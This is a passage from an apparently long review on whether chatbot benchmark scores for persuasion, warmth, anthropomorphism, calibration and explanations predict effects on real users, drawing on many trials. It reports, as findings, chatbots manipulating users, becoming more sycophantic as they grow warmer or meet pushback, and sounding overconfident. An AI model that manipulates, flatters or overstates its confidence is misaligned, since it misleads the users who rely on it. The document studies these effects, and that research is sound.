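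The eight cues in the DeepMind study don't include the number of claims a chatbot makes, so one that calmly lists dozens of factual claims for one side could score close to zero for manipulation and still be the most persuasive on the market. Whether that is harmful depends largely on whether the claims are true, and in the 2025 experiments the methods that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to emphasise information, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% under other instructions.

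People seem to have been persuaded by the quantity of claims, whether or not they were true. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, the total number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims predicted 75%. Participants were also bad at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A benchmark meant to predict false beliefs would therefore need to measure both how many claims a model makes and how many are wrong, because users' resistance and complaints would not reveal the problem.

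### Opinions, actions and time

A score that predicts changes in opinion may not predict what people do. In the DeepMind studies, the chatbots strengthened and reversed beliefs about investments far more often than flip cards did, but made little difference to how many people asked to see an adviser. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, and in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action.

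Their own fundraising experiment shows that AI can affect behaviour too. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional canvasser. Those who talked to Claude gave 14.7 pence more on average. But the researchers had told Claude to explain what a donation would achieve, so the experiment tested that strategy, not whether the number of claims predicts donations.

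The effects also shrink with time. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fundraising experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. The close relationship with the number of claims concerns opinions measured straight after a conversation, when the effect is largest.

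## Human-likeness and warmth scores and users' attachment

Attachment to a chatbot develops over repeated use, so testing whether warmth scores predict it takes weeks. Most of the useful evidence comes from a few long trials. It is easier to study whether a chatbot seems human to users, and one benchmark included a user study of this.

### A benchmark published with a user study

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduced AnthroBench, a Google DeepMind benchmark of how often a chatbot acts as if it were human. It covers 14 behaviours in four groups: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, claims to have feelings or other inner states, and relationship-building, such as empathy and validation. LLM judges label 13 of them, and a simple count measures the other, the use of words like "I" and "my".

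Each conversation opens with one of 960 messages meant to draw out these behaviours. The messages are set in friendship, life coaching, career development and everyday planning. One basic question is "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" In one version, the user first says they feel burnt out and miss the time when everything was easier. A simulated user then keeps the conversation going for five turns. Three judges read every reply, and a behaviour counts as present if at least two find it.

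The researchers then tested whether the scores match what people perceive. They prompted one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to show the behaviours very often and another to show them rarely, and used AnthroBench to confirm that the two versions differed. They randomly assigned 1,101 people to talk to one of the versions for 10 to 20 minutes. Afterwards, people rated how human-like the chatbot was and described it in a short paragraph. A language model estimated from these paragraphs whether people had described the chatbot more like a person or a thing.

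People rated the human-like version 4 out of 5 on average and the other version 3.25. The published statistics imply that a random user of the human-like version would give a higher rating than a random user of the other about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. People's descriptions of the two versions differed in the same direction, though less clearly. At the median, people were about four times as likely to describe the human-like version in human terms as in non-human terms, compared with three times for the other version.

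Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the benchmark predicts users' perceptions, and it does for these two versions. But both are extremes, one well above the ordinary Gemini and one well below it, whereas the four commercial models they scored had similar profiles. The study also can't show whether perceptions rise steadily between the extremes or which of the 14 behaviours caused the difference. For example, a few claims about childhood might affect perceptions more than saying "I", however often the model says it.

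The outcome measured is also very close to the behaviour being scored. If a chatbot talks about its childhood and people then call it human-like, they have noticed what it was told to do. This is useful evidence that the judges label something people can perceive, but it doesn't show that anyone became attached to the chatbot.

### Five levels of warmth

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measured attachment directly and used five versions of a model instead of two. The versions differed in how *relationship-seeking* they were, which covers using humour, displaying emotion, claiming lived experience, talking about themselves and taking a friend's interest in the user.

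They made the versions by changing the model internally instead of prompting it. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a series of layers. The researchers took Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, and trained a list of numbers, v, to add to the activations at one layer:

steered activation = original activation + λ × v

They trained v on pairs of replies so that adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding one more likely. The multiplier λ sets the direction and strength of this effect. The model behaves as usual at λ = 0, is very warm and social at 1, and is cold and formal at −1. The other two versions used 0.5 and −0.5.

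Steering is also harder for users to undo than prompting. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, prompted models' scores shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models' scores shifted by less than 0.25 points.

In a calibration study before the main trials, 297 people read conversations produced at different doses, had some of their own, and rated the model on scales such as cold to warm and tool to friend. Perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with the dose, λ, while coherence ratings did not change significantly. People in the main trials are therefore unlikely to have reacted to garbled writing instead of warmth.

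In the larger trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either their emotional lives or UK policy, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones in the four-week trial. The first eight outcomes use scales from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations (SD).

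| Outcome | Difference with relationship-seeking versions |
|---|---|
| Found the chatbot engaging | +7.4 |
| Liked the chatbot | +5.4 |
| Found the chatbot helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Felt understood by it | +10.3 |
| Felt sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Wanted to discuss problems with it or acted on its advice | +2.7 |
| Expected to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
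| Saw it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | 0.04 SD (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10) |

Warmth increased attachment but didn't make people better or worse off on average. The intervals for health are narrow, so a large effect on ordinary adults over four weeks is unlikely. The trial can't rule out harm to a vulnerable minority or to people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day. It does show that whether a warmth score predicts effects on users depends on which effect is meant.

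Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship were highest at λ = 0.5 and lower at λ = 1, so more warmth did not always mean more attachment. A study that tested only the two extreme versions would have missed this peak. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people are put off when a machine displays too much emotion or claims experiences it can't have had.

### Effects that changed over four weeks

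In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. People grew tired of the warm versions and gradually came to like the cold ones more than they had at first. A benchmark validated against ratings from one conversation would therefore overestimate how much people continue to enjoy a warm chatbot.

People's sadness when each week's conversations ended rose over the month with every version, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" a chatbot more while "liking" it less, a pattern also seen in addiction. The evidence for this growing gap is weaker than for the average effects in the table, because the difference in how fast sadness rose was only just significant (p = 0.045) and most of the overall rise came in the last week, when people were about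 to lose access.

About 23% of individual participants wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, and relationship-seeking versions produced roughly one extra case for every 23 people. But the study measured wanting with a single weekly question, so some people probably fell into this group because of random variation in their answers.

At the end, participants could also choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. This was a useful check because it didn't rely on people describing their own feelings. Overall, 44% did, and they reported much more sadness than those who didn't. But people with the warm versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with the cold ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of those who did, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

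The topic of conversation sometimes had a larger effect than the chatbot's warmth. Discussing emotions instead of policy raised the measure of wanting to discuss problems or acting on advice by 8.6 points, about three times the effect of warmth. It also slightly worsened people's emotional health (by 0.06 SD). A chatbot with a low warmth score could therefore still have many users who come to depend on it for emotional support, if that is what they use it for.

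### Reading a score as an expected effect

Kirk and colleagues also gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 rate how relationship-seeking the replies were from 1 to 10. They rated the five steered versions of Llama in the same way. This gives a possible way to turn a benchmark score into a forecast about users:

1. Score a product's replies.
2. Find the dose, λ, at which the steered Llama receives the same score.
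3. Look up what happened to people who used Llama at that dose.

If g(λ) is the steered model's score at each dose and f(λ) is the outcome in the trial, then:

expected outcome = f(g⁻¹(score))

The median model from 2025 scored the same as Llama at λ = 0.28 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.39), just below the dose that produced the most attachment. If the forecast is right, making such a model somewhat warmer would increase attachment, but making it much warmer would reduce it. The same one-point rise in score could therefore increase users' attachment to one product and reduce it for another.

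The trial also gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. The warm versions had an average λ of 0.75 and the cold ones −0.75, and sadness at the end of the week differed by 6 points out of 100. If the relationship were linear, each unit of λ would correspond to 4 points, and two products with λ of 0.2 and 0.4 would differ by about 0.8 points. The actual relationship is curved, so the difference could be larger or smaller, but it is probably much smaller than the effect of switching between extremes.

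Measuring such a small difference directly would be very expensive. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, a simple trial would need about 15,000 people per product to detect the difference 80% of the time. The main advantage of the calibrated scale is that it can estimate the difference without new participants.

Researchers could also use the five steered versions to check other benchmarks. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) sorts replies to 368 prompts into those that reinforce companionship, those that maintain boundaries and those that are neutral. In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?*, Zhou, Guan and Zhang (2026) give 32 models a questionnaire designed to measure people's anxiety and avoidance in close relationships, then observe how some of the models behave in conversations. If the steered versions' scores on either test did not rise with λ, that test would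 probably be measuring something other than the warmth that affected people in the trial.

### What the forecast assumes

The forecast depends on two models with the same score behaving the same way. But the score combines several behaviours, so one model could reach a 6 by claiming to have feelings and another by asking about the user's day. If only one of these behaviours makes people attached, the two models will have different effects.

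It also assumes nothing else about the product matters. Llama-3.1-70B is much smaller than today's leading models, and a more capable chatbot might be better company at the same level of warmth. Memory made little difference to most outcomes in the trial, which is somewhat reassuring. Sycophancy is a bigger problem because it increased along with warmth, from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5 on the researchers' tests. Some of the attachment may therefore come from being agreed with. A product that was warm but willing to disagree would get the same warmth score but might have a weaker effect.

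Another assumption, that single replies represent weeks of conversation, may be wrong. For nine of the 14 behaviours in AnthroBench, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply. The steering applied to Llama also stayed constant, whereas an ordinary chatbot may become friendlier as its user does.

The forecast applies most directly to people like those in the trial, who were UK adults paid to have short daily conversations. It would be a poor guide to how a teenager who talks to a companion app all evening would respond. The position of the peak is also uncertain, because the researchers tested no doses between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1.

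Kirk and colleagues placed 100 models on the scale but ran their trials only with Llama, so forecasts for other models are untested. A trial of several real products with very different scores would test all these assumptions at once.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab compared versions of ChatGPT running GPT-4o. It gives results for 981 people whom the researchers asked to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a voice with a professional manner or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or no set topic.

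Standard questionnaires measured four outcomes:

- loneliness, from 1 to 4
- contact with family and friends, from 0 to 5
- emotional dependence on the chatbot, including distress at being separated from it, from 1 to 5
- problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences, from 1 to 5

Loneliness fell slightly over the month, but so did contact with other people. Since everyone in the trial used a chatbot, these changes could have come from the season or something else that month rather than the chatbot.

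The researchers also had language models label the chatbot's messages, which makes it possible to compare a warmth score with dependence.

| | Text | Professional voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages showing empathy | 47.4% | 28.5% | 42.7% |
| Messages validating the user's feelings | 15.5% | 8.7% | 10.7% |
| Average daily use | 4.35 minutes | 5.56 minutes | 6.16 minutes |
| Emotional dependence compared with text, adjusted for time spent | – | −0.07 | −0.11 |

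The text chatbot showed the most empathy and had the most dependent users, as a warmth score would predict. But users of the engaging voice were not more dependent than users of the professional voice, even though the engaging voice showed much more empathy. A comparison of three versions that also differ in how people communicate with them can't establish whether the score is valid. It does show that a chatbot can sound more human without making people more dependent, at least at average levels of use.

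Adjusting for time spent makes these differences hard to interpret. Voice chatbots led people to spend longer talking, and people who spent longer tended to have worse outcomes. If the extra time caused some of the harm, the adjustment removes part of the voice chatbot's effect. Someone choosing a product would want to know its total effect, including the effects of any extra use it causes.

Dropout is another reason for caution. A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that the researchers recruited 2,539 people but only 981 completed the trial. If different kinds of people dropped out of each version's group, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

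### How much people used the chatbot

People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent and had less contact with other people at the end of the trial, after adjustment for their starting levels. Phang and colleagues found that total time spent with the model predicted emotional engagement with it better than anything else they measured. They found no significant evidence that the chatbot's personality changed how users behaved towards it.

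Time spent, however, accounted for less than 5% of the variation in how people's social contact changed (a correlation of −0.217). How lonely people were at the start strongly predicted how lonely they were at the end. Users' dependence also differed little between chatbots, by at most 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Even an accurate score for a model could therefore have helped the researchers only a little in predicting how a particular person would feel after a month.

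The researchers did not randomise how long people used the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to heavier use as well as resulting from it. People who had less social contact at the start later used it slightly more. A later experiment gives better evidence that use itself affects loneliness. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports that loneliness fell more among 306 people assigned to stop using AI for two weeks than among 319 in a control group. The participants knew they had given up AI, so expecting to benefit may have affected their answers. The experiment compared using AI with not using it, so it can't show whether a warmer chatbot would have left people lonelier than a colder one.

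Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary use by running automatic classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveying over 4,000 users. In an initial sample of about 400,000 conversations, most signs of emotional involvement were 3 to 10 times as common with voice as with text. In the trial, where people couldn't choose between voice and text, voice did not clearly produce more of these signs. People who want emotional contact probably choose voice, which would make voice look like the cause in data from ordinary use alone.

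Emotional use was also concentrated in a small group. Among about 6,000 heavy voice users, most rarely or never triggered a typical classifier for emotional use, while a few triggered it in over half of their conversations. Two models with the same average warmth score could affect this group very differently, and a trial with ordinary adults might not reveal the difference.

### The same empathy, experienced differently

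A reanalysis of the trial seems to support warmth scores more strongly. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined whether people would rather discuss personal issues with an AI or a human. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9% over the month. It rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned personal topics and by 9.5 points among those with no set topic, but fell slightly among those assigned non-personal topics.

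The preference was also more common among people whose chatbot had been warmer. A person's odds of choosing AI at the end were 1.98 times as high for each standard deviation increase in how often the chatbot validated their feelings. The figures for affection and empathy were 1.80 and 1.79. These calculations adjusted for people's original preference, their assigned topic and the type of chatbot.

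But users' own behaviour predicted the change about as well, with odds ratios of 1.91 for sharing problems and 1.85 for seeking support. GPT-4o mostly validates feelings when users have expressed some, so its warmth may simply reflect which users confided in it. Like others across one product's users, these correlations don't show that a warmer model would shift preferences more.

Shi and colleagues also ran two short experiments that show why an empathy score may not predict whether people feel understood. Participants chose to discuss an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger, but the researchers then assigned them to one at random. Those who got the AI talked to GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.6 for five minutes.

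People who had wanted an AI found it more empathetic than people who had wanted a human did. Yet an LLM judge's scores showed no difference in empathy between the replies the two groups received. Those scores may have been accurate, but the effect of the replies depended on what the person had wanted. If a company used the same chatbot for people who seek out AI support and for people who can't reach a human adviser, the second group would probably feel less understood, even though the chatbot's benchmark score would be the same.

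### Short-term liking and later well-being

Other recent trials suggest that how pleasant a conversation feels is a poor guide to later well-being. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes one that is directly relevant to the college, an experiment with 296 first-semester students. Every day for two weeks, they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a highly supportive chatbot or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. According to Fisher, in *The human advantage we're not leveraging*, both kinds of conversation generally made students feel good at the time. But only those who texted another student were less lonely afterwards (by around 9%, according to 404 Media), and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

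A much larger experiment supports the same conclusion. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that researchers followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks and found that talking to a chatbot could make people feel better about the conversation but leave them lonelier.

Chatbots can help, however. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, a well-being app, in a randomised trial at several institutions. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but faster among students who had the app. Flourish and the chatbot in the UBC experiment were both meant to be supportive, so a warmth score might not have predicted that only Flourish would help. What a chatbot encourages people to do between conversations may matter more, although these trials did not test this.

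Users can also give lower ratings to a chatbot that helps them more. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot with different levels of empathy. Over six weeks, participants tried all three. They often rated the version without empathy as more engaging and useful, but their step counts rose more with the empathetic ones. They also struggled to tell the versions apart, so a developer who checked an empathy score against users' impressions might have concluded that empathy made no difference. The study had only 13 participants, so the difference in steps could easily be due to chance. A larger trial could test whether an empathy benchmark predicts users' ratings or their step counts.

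## Confidence and explanation scores and users' reliance

People who can't check a chatbot's answer have to judge it by how sure the chatbot sounds and how well it explains the answer. Benchmarks can score a model on both. Those scores should be compared with users' *reliance*, which means acting on a model's output. Reliance is appropriate when people follow correct answers and reject wrong ones.

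### Calibrated models and overconfident users

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. One common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group the answers by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

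Another measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a model that was always 50% confident would score 0.25. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. The score measures the model's confidence, but users see only its wording, so Pro's lower score doesn't show that its users will be better at judging when to believe it.

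Suppose the internal confidence of the college's chatbot is accurate, but it begins every reply with "The answer is". Students take this wording to mean that the chatbot is about 90% sure.

| | Answers | Correct | Model's confidence | Students' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the model knows well | 50 | 45 | 90% | 90% |
| Questions it is unsure about | 50 | 25 | 50% | 90% |

The model's ECE is zero, but the students' is 0.20 because they are 90% confident in answers that are right 70% of the time. They accept all 30 wrong answers. If the chatbot's replies had shown its lower confidence in the second group, the students could have checked those 50 answers and caught 25 of the 30 mistakes.

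Telling students that the chatbot is right 70% of the time would not solve this. They would be 70% confident in every answer, which would bring their ECE down to zero, but they still wouldn't know which answers to check. Researchers use the AUC (the same statistic as the flattery benchmark's AUROC) to measure discrimination, the ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Here the AUC is how often a correct answer gets more confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. In this example the model's AUC is 0.74 and the students' is 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

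### What people think the model knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. The 301 participants saw only the question and the model's answer with an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

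The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations did worse, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, and tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The size of the overestimate may differ in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly, and participants may have expected the accuracy they were used to. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling which answers were wrong.

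In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and the length of the explanation. More assured wording made people more confident, and so did longer explanations. Long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words, produced more confidence than short ones of 24 to 34 words, which produced more than a bare statement of how sure the model was. The extra text did not help people spot mistakes. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement. An update that made a chatbot wordier could therefore make its users more overconfident without changing its calibration score.

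Steyvers and colleagues also estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the existing judgements in which the two happened to match. In these, people's confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the answers they chose were no more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases and the model was right in 39%. They didn't know a better answer even when they could recognise a doubtful one. Students with a textbook to hand might benefit more from being told when the model is unsure.

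### How phrasing changes reliance

Chatbots may sound so sure partly because of their training. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traces their overconfident wording to training on human feedback, in which the people who rate replies are biased against expressions of uncertainty.

In *Rel-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) designed a trivia game to measure how such wording affects users. Players see a question and the beginning of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's…", but not the answer. They can either rely on the agent or say that they will look the answer up later. Relying on the agent wins a point if the agent is right and loses one if it is wrong, while choosing to look the answer up scores nothing. In one experiment, 50 people played with two agents. Both often used moderately confident phrases, but one also used very confident phrases and the other also used doubtful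 ones.

| Type of phrase | Relied on the confident agent | Relied on the unconfident agent |
|---|---|---|
| Very confident ("I'm certain it's…") | 95.2% | – |
| Moderate ("I'm pretty sure it's…") | 52.4% | 57.4% |
| Doubtful ("It could be…") | – | 9.6% |

Players relied on the same moderate phrases slightly more when they came from the agent that usually sounded less sure. They also relied on moderate phrases more often for college maths (58.5% of the time) than for law (49.6%). Zhou and colleagues therefore argue that calibration scores are not enough, since two models with identical scores could lead people to behave differently.

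They are right in principle, but the differences between settings are much smaller than the differences between phrases, for which reliance ranged from under 10% to over 95%. Friendly greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by only 1.7 percentage points on average. The 5-point gap between the two agents is also less certain than it looks, because the significance test treated resampled data as new observations. A benchmark that scored how sure a model sounds might therefore predict reliance quite well in this game. It would probably do worse in ordinary use, where people also see the answer and can judge whether it is plausible.

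The language of the conversation can change which score looks worse. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had bilingual people play a similar game in English and in French, German or Japanese. They combined the results with a test of how often models were wrong when they sounded certain:

overreliance risk = share of confident answers that are wrong × share of confident answers people rely on

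For GPT-4o, the results in French and Japanese were:

French: 15.97% × 54.54% = 8.7%

Japanese: 14.85% × 78.91% = 11.7%

French looks slightly riskier than Japanese when only the model's errors are counted, but Japanese looks riskier when people's behaviour is included. These figures give the risk per confident answer, and GPT-4o hedged in most of its Japanese answers, so they don't show that Japanese speakers accept more mistakes overall. However, Japanese speakers were also more willing than English speakers to rely on hedged answers.

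Rathi and colleagues also point out that people rely on plain statements ("The answer is…") even more than on emphatic ones. If a benchmark counted words like "definitely", a developer could improve a model's score by removing those words without making users more careful about relying on its answers.

### An earlier lesson from explainable AI

Researchers were testing AI explanations on people before chatbots became common. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) examined two popular shortcuts for testing them in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI decisions understandable. One was to give people a stand-in task, usually predicting what the AI would decide, and the other was to ask them how much they trusted the system.

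The simulated AI classified photographed meals as high in fat or not, and was right three-quarters of the time. Its explanations were either pictures of similar meals or lists of the ingredients it had recognised. In the stand-in task, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions. In the real task, another 65 people saw its recommendation with one of these explanations and judged the meal themselves.

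| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the stand-in task (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust in the real task (out of 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct judgements in the real task when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgements in the real task when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Results from the stand-in task wrongly predicted which explanation people would trust in the real task, and trust in the real task wrongly predicted which explanation helped them catch the AI's mistakes. The differences in trust were small, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

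The researchers suspect that the tasks gave different results because predicting the AI's decision forces people to study its explanation, whereas someone judging a meal can ignore it. An LLM judge that scores explanations also reads every word, so its high score may poorly predict an explanation's effect on someone who skims.

### Do explanations make people accept wrong answers?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the kinds of explanation that chatbots now provide. They took problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam and recruited high-school graduates, who could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each person saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each one they judged correctly. The researchers randomly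 assigned 25 people to each of five conditions.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | – |
| An argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
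| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and full reasoning persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only arguments for and against help people tell the difference. The figures don't support such a strong conclusion. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more correct answers than those who saw no explanation, but no more wrong ones. The gap between the two rates was about 21 percentage points with either full reasoning or arguments for and against, but only 6 points with no explanation. The study's own measure of false trust, shown in the fourth column, was highest when people had no explanation.

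People accepted wrong answers more often, by 3.8 points, only when shown the one-sided argument. Each rate is based on about 100 judgements, so a difference of up to roughly 14 points could easily be due to chance. The possible benefit of showing arguments for and against is just as uncertain. People accepted about half of the wrong answers whatever they saw, and that finding is much clearer.

Scoring explanations by how much people like them can be misleading. The one-sided argument got the best helpfulness ratings and had the highest rate of accepted mistakes. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they didn't.

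### Stated trust and observed reliance

Asking people whether they trust a chatbot is easier than watching what they do with its answers, but their stated trust often doesn't match their behaviour. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed research on automation and found that the average correlation across people between trust in a system and dependence on it was quite low.

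In Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues' *PaperTrail* (2026), a tool for checking an AI's claims lowered users' trust in the AI but apparently not their reliance on it. Twenty-six researchers at NASA edited AI-written drafts about scientific papers, once with ordinary source citations and once with the tool, which showed which of the AI's claims the papers supported. With the tool, their trust fell from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7. Yet they kept about as much of the draft, scoring 0.75 with the tool and 0.73 without it on a scale where 1 means no changes. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that limited time and the effort of learning the tool kept people from acting on their doubts. The study was small, and keeping text does not show misplaced reliance if the text was correct.

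Users' ability to spot errors can also change while their trust stays about the same. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a model's reasoning about whether something in a picture was morally acceptable. The researchers had added an error to most of the explanations. When the wording was hedged, 50.4% of people reported an error, compared with 40.5% when it was confident, but trust and agreement with the verdict hardly changed. These percentages seem to include explanations without errors, so some of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms with confident wording. A company that surveyed its users only about trust would still have missed the change.

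Park and colleagues' results also suggest why trust ratings miss so much. People who noticed an error in a flawed explanation rated their trust at 1.99 out of 7. Those who missed the error rated it at 3.12, close to the 3.23 that people gave to explanations with no error. People are likely to act on the mistakes they don't notice, and those mistakes barely lowered their trust ratings.

Stated trust may still help a company that wants to know whether people will choose its product. But a benchmark meant to protect users from a model's mistakes has to predict how much they actually rely on the model. For the same reason, the college can't use the conflicting trust ratings of sycophantic chatbots to determine whether students would believe unearned praise.

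The benchmark would also have to predict reliance on correct and wrong answers separately, because a change that leads people to reject more wrong answers can also lead them to reject more correct ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right, and people accept them at the rates that Palod and colleagues found. If the chatbot shows arguments for and against each answer instead of its full reasoning, people accept about 7 fewer wrong answers but reject about 66 more correct ones. That could be worthwhile for questions about doses of medicine, but probably not for help with homework.

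Researchers could test whether a calibration score is useful for choosing a product by giving people the same questions with several chatbots and letting them accept each answer or look it up. If it is, people using the better-calibrated chatbots should accept more of the correct answers, fewer of the wrong ones, or both. Steyvers and colleagues' data are not enough to test this, because they cover only three models and GPT-4o answered different questions from the other two.

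## Whether simulated users can stand in for people

Trials with people are slow and expensive, and researchers must run a new one for each new model. Some trials would also be unethical, such as asking people with psychosis to test whether a chatbot feeds their delusions. *SimAI* (2026) notes that researchers have relied on psychologists to play the vulnerable user in such cases. A language model can play the part far more often and at much lower cost.

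The purpose of a test determines which aspects of real users a simulated user has to reproduce. If the test measures how often a chatbot flatters students, the simulated user has to write as students do, because what users type affects how the chatbot replies. If the test is meant to predict whether students will overrate their essays, the simulated user's opinion of the essay also has to change as a student's would after reading the praise.

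Many checks of simulated users test only whether their messages are believable. *HAICOSYSTEM* (2024), an early framework for testing the safety of AI agents, reports that its simulated users were believable in 92% of 100 sampled conversations. ImpactBench's realism ratings are similar evidence. A simulated student could write believable messages and still react to praise in ways real students would not.

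### How simulated users talk

Simulated users often talk differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The simulated users were more cooperative than the people and more similar to one another. They gave more information at the start and pushed back less when a conversation went wrong, and many rated the agents more favourably.

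These differences could distort a sycophancy score. Claude was more sycophantic when users pushed back, so a simulator that rarely pushes back would make a chatbot look less sycophantic than it is in use. Benchmarks that instruct the simulated user to argue or apply pressure could make it look more sycophantic than it is.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) also found that changing the model that plays the user changed agents' success rates on τ-bench by up to 9 percentage points. Compared with tests on people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, the simulations underestimated how well agents did on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, so adding or subtracting a constant would not correct the errors. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

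Akbulut and colleagues used both real and simulated participants in their study of manipulation. When they told Gemini to use manipulative cues, 64.5% of its replies to simulated participants contained one, compared with 30.3% of its replies to people. When they gave it only a goal, the rates were 22.3% and 8.8%. A developer using only the simulation would have correctly found that explicit instructions roughly tripled the rate of manipulative replies, but would have overestimated users' exposure to them by a factor of more than two.

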